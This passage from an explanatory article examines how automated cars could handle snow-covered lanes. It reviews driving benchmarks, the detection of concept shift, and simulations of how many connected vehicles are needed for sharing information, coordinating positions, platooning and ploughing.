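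Larger models, including some built on language models, might handle unfamiliar scenes by reasoning about them. Wagner, Taş and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), using 1,000 unusual scenes recorded over two years, including adverse weather and construction zones. A planned path scores 10 if it resembles an expert's, 7 if it has the wrong speed, 4 if it ignores the navigation instruction, 1 if it leaves the road and 0 if it crashes. It can lose up to two points for being jerky or winding.

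The best reasoning model, Alpamayo 2, averaged 5.06, compared with 3.29 and 3.52 for two older driving models that do not reason in words. Another reasoning model, AutoVLA, scored 3.13, lower than both older models. The models also described one action and carried out another in 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. In one example, the model reasoned that the right side of its lane was closed and that it should slow down and steer left, but it continued straight at the same speed. Carrying out the stated action instead improved the score for 8 of the 10 models. In snow, such a model might correctly describe the tracks to its left and still steer for the middle of the marked lane.

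Scores are higher on Xu and colleagues' collection of rare scenes. Expert raters scored possible paths from 0 to 10, and a model's score depends on which of these its own path resembles. *NativeDrive* (2026) reached 7.86 on the test set, the highest among the listed methods trained without reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Its developers also trained it on two other driving datasets because the rare-scene set was so small. The two benchmarks score paths differently, so the gap between 5.06 and 7.86 does not measure progress.

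Both benchmarks compare the car's path with paths that human drivers took or raters approved, not with the lane markings, so a car could score well for following an improvised lane. But their overall scores combine snow with many other conditions, and the other vehicles in their recorded scenes don't react to the car. The benchmarks therefore can't show how a driver in the ruts would respond to the car coming alongside.

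### Watching the tracks and the traffic

The half-metre error in the two-storm example came from missing information. If the car can detect the tracks, or other vehicles driving in them, its inputs differ between the storms, and a single rule such as "drive where the others drive" may be right after both. The concept shift then becomes a covariate shift, which more training examples can fix. This is the most direct answer to the argument that the correct path moves.

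*Tracking the Invisible* shows how to train such software without fixing the correct path in advance. The researchers recorded a car's path by satellite positioning, then projected onto each image the route the wheels took after it was captured. Each label shows where the car drove in that day's snow, and driving after a new storm produces new labels. The quality of the labels depends on the driver's choice of path, and a network trained on them works only if some trace of the tracks appears in its colour or thermal image.

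If the wind has covered the tracks, a car can infer the usual path from where other vehicles drive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its software assigns equal probability to traffic using the marked lane or a path a metre to the left, and that four in five drivers follow whichever path has become usual. Seeing one car on the left-hand path raises that path's probability to 80%, and seeing three in a row raises it to 98%.

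Real drivers provide less evidence than that because they follow each other. Three cars in a row may reflect only the first driver's decision, in which case the probability should stay closer to 80%. On an empty street, the car has no other drivers to watch and must choose a path that the next driver may copy.

Simulators could test whether driving software uses the positions of other cars. *Fail2Drive* (2026) runs driving models on pairs of simulated routes that have the same location and traffic and differ in only one way. A version for snow could keep the road's appearance the same and move the traffic a metre to the left. Software that drove the same path both times would not be responding to the other cars.

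### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A car that cannot be trained on every case might at least detect an unfamiliar one, then slow down, hand over to a driver or stop safely. Software can detect covariate shift, a change in the kind of inputs the car receives, by comparing those inputs with the training data. For example, it can measure how different a snow-covered street looks from a dry one.

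A detector of unfamiliar images fails to catch concept shift, in which the inputs keep the same distribution and only their relationship to the correct answer changes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that nobody can detect such a change without new labelled data. The detector therefore works best on unfamiliar scenes, a problem that more training images would also solve. It would raise no alarm on a snowy street that looks like hundreds in its training set but where traffic now runs a metre to the left.

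Driving has an advantage over most uses of machine learning here, because the paths of other vehicles provide the missing labels within seconds. Software could compare those paths with the mapped lane and treat a persistent gap as a warning. The same rule would find improvised lanes in recorded data. The check depends on human drivers, so it doesn't work on an empty road.

False alarms limit any such detector. Suppose it catches 99% of the miles with improvised lanes and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Over the invented fleet's million miles, it would catch 99 of the 100 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so a car that stopped at each one would be useless as a taxi. If the detector ran only on the 10,000 snowy miles, it would still catch the 99 real cases but raise only 99 false alarms. That would be tolerable if the car slowed down for each alarm, but probably not if it stopped.

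Stopping also causes problems. Waymo paused its San Francisco service on 18 November 2026 after several taxis that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Not driving on may have been the right choice, but the cars had already reached the water. Pausing again five days later, before the next storms, avoided that problem but also kept the cars from recording any examples of those storms.

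## How many vehicles must be connected or automated

Peter Goldberg of HERE Technologies, which sells digital maps, writes that cars could get round the uncertainty that rain, snow and fog cause for their sensors by sharing data about nearby vehicles and icy spots. CCAM also lists support from connected vehicles among the methods of its ROADVIEW project.

A more ambitious argument is that a single automated car must adapt to whatever lane human drivers improvise, but if most cars were connected, they could agree where the lane is, keep to it, and leave tracks for everyone else to follow. This argument combines a claim about sharing information with a claim about coordinating positions, and the two require very different shares of vehicles to be connected or automated.

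### Sharing information and coordinating positions

Before cars can share information about a road, one of them has to drive down it, record something useful, such as the position of the ruts, and upload it. If connected cars make up a share p of the traffic and arrive in random order, the chance that at least one of the last n cars was connected is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 5% of cars connected, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the last 50 was connected. On a road that carries 300 cars an hour, 50 cars pass in ten minutes.

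Neighbouring cars can coordinate their positions only if they are connected at the same moment. If a share p of cars is connected, the chance that two neighbours both are is p², which is 0.25% when 5% of cars are connected and 36% when 60% are.

| Share of cars connected | At least one of the last 50 | Both of two neighbours | Only one of two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 0.01% | 2% |
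| 5% | 92% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 4% | 32% |
| 40% | over 99.9% | 16% | 48% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 36% | 48% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 81% | 18% |

The 92% is a little optimistic, because one report may be wrong. The chance of at least three reports from the last 50 cars is only 46%. The reports also have to give each car's sideways position accurately. *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning* (Mu, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) puts the error of commercial satellite receivers at 1 to 4 m. If each pass has an error of 1 m, averaging 25 independent passes reduces it to 0.2 m. With 5% of cars connected, 25 passes require 500 cars, which takes an hour and forty minutes at 300 cars an hour. By then a plough may have moved the track. A car that finds its position from a detailed map needs only one pass, so a few precise cars could be more useful than many ordinary ones.

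Sharing reports also takes more connected cars if no server stores them. Al Mallah, Quintero and Farooq (2019), in *Cooperative Evaluation of the Cause of Urban Traffic Congestion via Connected Vehicles*, simulated cars in Cologne that voted by short-range radio on why traffic had slowed, with bad weather as one possible cause. Enough voters had to be on the same stretch of road at the same time, and the method needed 63% to 75% of vehicles to be connected.

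A slippery-road warning is less demanding because it needs neither a vote nor a precise position. In *Large scale deployment of C-ITS*, Kotsi and Mitsakis (2023) simulated such warnings on the Athens ring motorway with about 4,500 vehicles. Warned drivers began to slow 500 m before the hazard instead of 150 m, and changed lanes less often. The researchers programmed the earlier slowing into the simulation, so the results show how much a warning helps if drivers obey it, but not how many drivers would.

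The last column of the table is a reason for caution about coordination. If connected cars agree to keep to the marked lane while all other cars stay in the ruts, two neighbouring cars conflict whenever only one of them is connected. The share of such pairs is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of cars that are connected. It rises until half the cars are connected, then falls. On this reasoning, a road could become more dangerous for years before it became safer.

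### A speed limit on Interstate 80

The Federal Highway Administration's *Wyoming Interstate 80 Testbed Case Study* found a similar rise and fall in crash risk, though for a different reason. It used the traffic simulator Vissim to model 23 miles (37 km) of freeway between Cheyenne and Laramie, a high, steep freight route. The researchers gave drivers different speeds, following gaps and viewing distances in clear, snowy and severe weather. They also closed one lane in four places for an hour each. Only trucks could be connected, and the share of connected trucks ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points.

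The measure of risk was inverse time-to-collision, which is the speed at which a vehicle is closing on the one ahead, divided by the gap between them. A car 50 m behind a truck and travelling 5 m/s faster has a value of 0.1 per second, so it would hit the truck in ten seconds if neither changed speed.

The first scheme sent connected trucks warnings of closed lanes and slower vehicles ahead. In severe weather, connecting all the trucks lowered the average risk by 20%. Risk fell by 24% for trucks and by 12% for cars, which had no equipment.

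The second scheme lowered the speed limit from 75 to 35 mph (121 to 56 km/h) when a storm arrived. Connected trucks received the new limit at once, while other drivers kept their speed until they saw a sign. The researchers first assumed that drivers behind a slowing truck would overtake it. Under that assumption, total risk rose as more trucks became connected, peaking about 10% above its starting level when 40% of trucks were connected. Risk then fell because there were enough slow trucks to block overtaking, and it was 18% below the starting level with every truck connected. When the researchers instead assumed that half or all of the other drivers would slow down too, risk fell by 25% or 27% without rising first.

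The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation Study Estimates That a Fleet of Connected Vehicles Would Improve Safety* (2022) describes the hump in risk as an increase at penetration rates below 40%. Risk was highest at 40%, so this does not mean that the scheme is safe from that rate upwards. The 40% is a share of trucks only, which make up 30% to 55% of the highway's annual traffic, so it equals 12% to 22% of all vehicles.

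The hump's existence depends on how drivers respond to a slow truck. The researchers found no measurement of that response, so they tried three values. The model also treats snow rather abstractly. Vehicles accelerate from a standstill at 3.5 m/s² in snow and 1.4 m/s² in clear weather, although 3.5 m/s² needs a friction coefficient of about 0.36, which would use all the grip of ordinary snow. The lanes stay in the same place in all weather. Time-to-collision is also calculated as if both vehicles were on the same path, so it would not detect a taxi in the marked lane brushing against a car in the ruts.

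### Steadier and denser traffic

*Exploring Weather-Related Connected Vehicle Applications for Improved Winter Travel* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that traffic becomes steadier once 60% of cars are connected. The researchers had hoped to test connected vehicles on real winter roads, but unforeseen difficulties prevented it. Instead, they simulated a line of cars on a 1 km road with 100 m of bad weather in the middle. The leading car drove at about 22 km/h, stopped for half a minute and set off again. With no connected cars, this caused a wave of braking that spread backwards through the line, but the wave nearly vanished when 60% of the cars were connected.

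Road capacity did not improve until more than 40% of cars were connected. The researchers explain that a connected car followed 0.6 seconds behind the car in front, instead of a human driver's 1.5, only when that car was connected too. Both cars are connected in 16% of neighbouring pairs when 40% of cars are connected, and in 36% when 60% are. The researchers say their figures are not meant as thresholds. Their tables give one set of driving parameters for human drivers and one for connected cars, and neither is specific to snow. The connected cars can accelerate about nine times as hard, so some of the improvement may come from acceleration rather than communication.

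*Evaluating Efficiency and Safety of Mixed Traffic with Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Hou, 2023) varied the driving with the weather. In snow, top speed fell from 33.5 to 23.5 m/s (121 to 85 km/h), and the hardest braking seems to have fallen from 7 to 2 m/s². The table gives road capacity, apparently in vehicles per hour.

| Share connected and automated | Clear weather | Snow | Gain in snow |
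|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,375 | 1,689 | none |
| 20% | 2,536 | 1,985 | 18% |
| 40% | 3,019 | 2,401 | 42% |
| 60% | 3,774 | 3,060 | 81% |
| 80% | 5,595 | 4,709 | 179% |
| 100% | 14,386 | 11,421 | 576% |

There is no threshold in these numbers. Capacity rises slowly at first and then steeply, with most of the gain in the last 20 percentage points. The top figure is hard to believe. If it is for a single lane, as the human-only figure suggests, 11,421 vehicles an hour at 85 km/h leaves 7.4 m from the front of one car to the front of the next, or about 3 m of clear road between them. At 2 m/s² each car would need about 140 m to stop. The cars would avoid a collision in an emergency only if they all braked at the same moment and equally hard, which a patch of ice under one of them would prevent.

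Automation can smooth traffic a little even when vehicles aren't connected. The University of Minnesota reports that the minivan from its winter tests sped up and slowed down more gradually than the car ahead in light and medium traffic, and more smoothly than all the human-driven cars it followed in stop-and-go traffic. Driving on real roads is a better kind of evidence than a simulated line of cars, but this result comes from one vehicle and concerns speed, not lane position.

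### Platoons and emergency braking

The newest simulations, from late 2025, are more detailed but don't include winter weather. Mu and colleagues studied platooning, in which a connected automated car receives the acceleration of the vehicle ahead by radio and can respond sooner. They based the simulated traffic on recordings of a Los Angeles freeway and ran 100 simulations of 100 vehicles each.

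With 10% of vehicles connected, an automated car spent 9.5% of its time in a platoon, and with 80% it spent 79.3%. These shares nearly equal the chance that the car in front is connected. When the researchers let a car link to the second vehicle ahead if the first had no radio, the 9.5% rose to 18.2%, close to the 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) that at least one of two vehicles is connected. Because the results match these probabilities so closely, they should carry over to snow, as long as the cars can recognise each other.

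A car took 4.5 seconds on average to match a radio message to the vehicle on its radar, longer than assumed in the calculation, and it wrongly classed about 6% of connected vehicles ahead as unconnected. The car compares the sideways position in the message with the one its radar measures, which would probably be harder where lanes have shifted or merged.

Connected cars can also change lanes to platoon with one another. When Mu and colleagues allowed this in simulation, platooning reached about 35% with only 6% of vehicles connected. On a snowy road, though, a car must cross the ridge between two sets of tracks each time it changes lanes. The simulated cars also followed 1.2 seconds behind the vehicle in front, a quarter of the gap drivers are advised to leave in snow.

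*Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues, 2025) compares radio with on-board sensors in emergency braking. Vehicles drive at 130 km/h on a 5 km motorway until one brakes at 9 m/s², which is possible only on a dry road. The drivers are human and take 2.5 seconds to react without a warning, or 0.75 seconds with one from sensors or radio.

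Sensors help any car that has them, so their benefit grows roughly in proportion to the share of equipped cars. A radio warning works only if both the braking car and the one behind have radios, so its benefit grows with about the square of the share. Collisions halved when 66% of vehicles had sensors alone, 55% had radio alone or 45% had both. At higher shares, radio prevents more collisions than sensors because it can reach past the vehicle in front, and in a pile-up the cars further back gain the most time to react. The researchers note that more than 30% of the world's vehicles already have such sensors, while radio is only beginning to be used.

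Part of this result should hold in snow, because two cars that travel at the same speed and brake equally hard need a gap equal to their speed multiplied by the reaction time, whatever the grip. At 130 km/h that gap is 90 m for an unwarned driver and 27 m for a warned one. Radio might matter more in a storm, because in the Wyoming model drivers can see 61 m in severe weather, while radios have a range of 300 m.

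On patchy ice, the cars no longer brake equally hard. If the leader is on snow and the follower on ice, the follower needs 70 m more than the leader to stop from 50 km/h. A warning that saves 1.75 seconds saves only 24 m. The follower would need to know about the ice in advance, through shared friction estimates.

### Lanes that can move

In all of these simulations, the lanes appear to stay fixed when it snows, although the vehicles set their speed and gap and sometimes change lanes.

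The closest research to this question is on lane-free traffic, a proposal for connected cars to spread across the full width of roads without lane markings. Syed, Rostami-Shahrbabaki and Bogenberger (2025), in *Can Human Drivers and Connected Autonomous Vehicles Co-exist in Lane-Free Traffic?*, simulated it on a 1 km ring road. Each connected car had a target position across the road that depended on its desired speed, and it could nudge other connected cars by radio. Simulated human drivers ignored the nudges and kept a safe distance from whatever was ahead. They also partly represented unconnected automated cars because, the researchers argued, such cars may already be trying to imitate human driving.

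If a road's maximum capacity is 100 when every car is connected, it falls to 80 when 95% are connected and the rest have human drivers, to a little over 50 when 60% are connected, and to a little over 40 when all have human drivers. By these figures, most of the benefit comes well above the 60% or so at which Syed and colleagues conclude the major benefits start. Letting connected cars form corridors around human drivers added nearly 10% at best.

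The study shows that a few cars that don't take part can disrupt an agreed arrangement of positions, which suggests that agreed lanes in snow could have the same problem. The comparison is loose, though, because lane-free traffic spreads out to use the whole road, whereas drivers in snow want to bunch together where the surface is best. The ring road also had no snow, and the researchers had no data on how people would drive without lanes, so they used a model of traffic in countries where drivers pay little attention to lanes.

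Several studies report a figure of about 60%, but for different effects, and none of these figures is the share of connected or automated vehicles at which cars could keep to a common lane under snow. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) also reports that the gains at a simulated junction levelled off at about 60%, though the number of vehicles getting through varied by only 1.2% across all penetration rates. In other studies, 60% is the share at which speeds in a single line of cars became steadier, or at which lane-free driving began to bring benefits. Shi and colleagues tested shares 20 points apart, so the true value behind their 60% could be anywhere above 40%.

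That claim therefore rests on reasoning and on the lane-free analogy. The reasoning is sound, since cars cannot agree with neighbours they cannot contact, but it does not establish how large a share of connected cars would be enough. That share is unknown and may depend mostly on what the unconnected drivers do.

### Tracks do the work of a radio

The University of Minnesota's *The Future of Mobility* points out that drivers already converge on shared lanes by sight, without any communication. They follow the tracks that earlier vehicles left. These tracks are always up to date, and every driver can see them, whatever the car's age or make. By this argument, no vehicles need to be connected or automated.

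Drivers on snowy roads converge on a lane even when their cars can't communicate, but it is not necessarily a good lane. They may straddle two marked lanes or polish a rut to ice, and no single driver can do much about it. The tracks also disappear in drifting snow, when drivers need them most. A stored record of where traffic drove ten minutes earlier would still be available, and it requires only information sharing, which works with few connected cars.

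An automated car that can follow tracks doesn't need the cars around it to be connected either. If track-following software becomes reliable, the first automated car in a town could use it on the first snowy day, while coordination would have to wait until most other cars were connected or automated. Track following is therefore probably the better choice for a company that wants to run a winter service soon.

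Track-following leaves some hard cases, chiefly two-way roads with a single shared strip. Two connected cars approaching each other there could agree by radio to move over. On the Yukon bend described earlier, where drivers could see 151 m ahead, a radio range of 300 m would have given the two vehicles 7.6 seconds before they met instead of less than four, if the hillside had not blocked the signal. But when 5% of cars are connected, only one oncoming car in 20 can coordinate this way. A connected car's software therefore has to be able to give way without help, and the radio adds a margin of safety but cannot replace that ability.

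### Rival fleets and shared mistakes

The arithmetic also holds only if all connected cars exchange data. Waymo shares its slippery-spot alerts within its own fleet, and a competitor has little commercial reason to share its cars' data with other companies. If 60% of cars are connected but belong equally to three companies that don't share, the chance that two neighbours can communicate is 3 × 0.2² = 12%, compared with 36% if all three shared data. If 5% of cars are connected and split in the same way, the chance that at least one of the last 50 cars belonged to your own company is 57%, compared with a 92% chance that at least one was connected. A lack of sharing between companies therefore reduces cars' ability to coordinate with their neighbours more than their ability to get information from cars that passed earlier.

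One reply is that cars need not share everything. The Greek pilot and the braking study both use messages in a standard format that any maker can adopt, and a warning about ice reveals few commercial secrets. A regulator could require companies to share hazards while letting them keep their maps and driving records. Cars can also observe vehicles that share nothing. A taxi with lidar measures the positions of the dozen cars around it, whatever their make, so a fleet that makes up 1% of traffic may record the paths of far more than 1% of vehicles.

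A greater worry is that many connected cars could keep repeating a bad path. A fleet that retrains on its own driving runs the same risk, but with a shared record, a bad path taken by the first car after the plough would spread within minutes, and later cars would follow it more exactly than people would. Human drivers wander a little, which widens the tracks and sometimes uncovers better ones. Cars that steer to within a few centimetres would press the same two narrow strips into the snow, and might polish them to ice sooner.

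Al Mallah and colleagues had a similar problem with their congestion reports, where one car's false alarm spread uncertainty to the others. They made the cars vote before accepting a report, which improved the estimates by 48%. Voting works when each car makes its own observations, so cars that had all followed the first one's path would add no evidence for that path.

Designers could reduce the risk by counting only the cars that chose their path without the shared record, by letting records expire after a few minutes, or by having cars deliberately vary their position slightly. They could also limit how far the shared lane may move from the mapped one. On a road with few connected cars, human drivers would correct a bad record by taking a different path. The danger therefore grows with the share of connected cars, and a mistake would be hardest to undo once that share is high enough for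 coordination.

### Starting with the ploughs

Road agencies could make some of this unnecessary by clearing the lane lines first, as the University of Minnesota suggests. Visible lines help automated cars regardless of how many are on the road, and they help human drivers too. They also bring all vehicles back to the same lanes, which radios cannot do while most cars lack them. However, falling snow covers the lines again between plough passes.

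Faster ploughing also helps. In the Wyoming simulation, sending four ploughs in pairs from both ends of the road, instead of all from one end, cut the clearing time from 86 to 57 minutes, whether 20% or 80% of trucks were connected. A companion study in the Federal Highway Administration's *Implementation of Analysis, Modeling, and Simulation Tools* used connected cars to plan ploughs' routes around Chicago, and tested how well the cars could measure traffic when they made up 1%, 5% and 10% of vehicles. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, routes planned this way brought freeway speeds back from about 20 to 60 mph (32 to 97 km/h) in the severe case, and did better than a fixed plan.

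Roadside transmitters are another way to help connected cars without waiting for other cars to be connected. The CAVH group's 2020 project, *CAV Adverse Weather Simulation*, modelled a route from Madison to Chicago's O'Hare Airport in which roadside units send the position of snow-covered lanes to connected automated cars. Only these cars use the lanes, so human drivers can't make conflicting tracks in them. But while few cars are connected, the reserved lanes would be nearly empty, which could frustrate drivers stuck in the lanes beside them.

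It might be cheaper to connect the ploughs. A plough clears the first strip of road, so if it recorded that strip's position precisely and transmitted it, the cars behind could locate the usable road before any of them had made a track. Wyoming already uses information from its ploughs when setting speed limits. It has about 60 ploughs for the 402 miles (647 km) of Interstate 80, and connecting them would be much easier than connecting 60% of the traffic.
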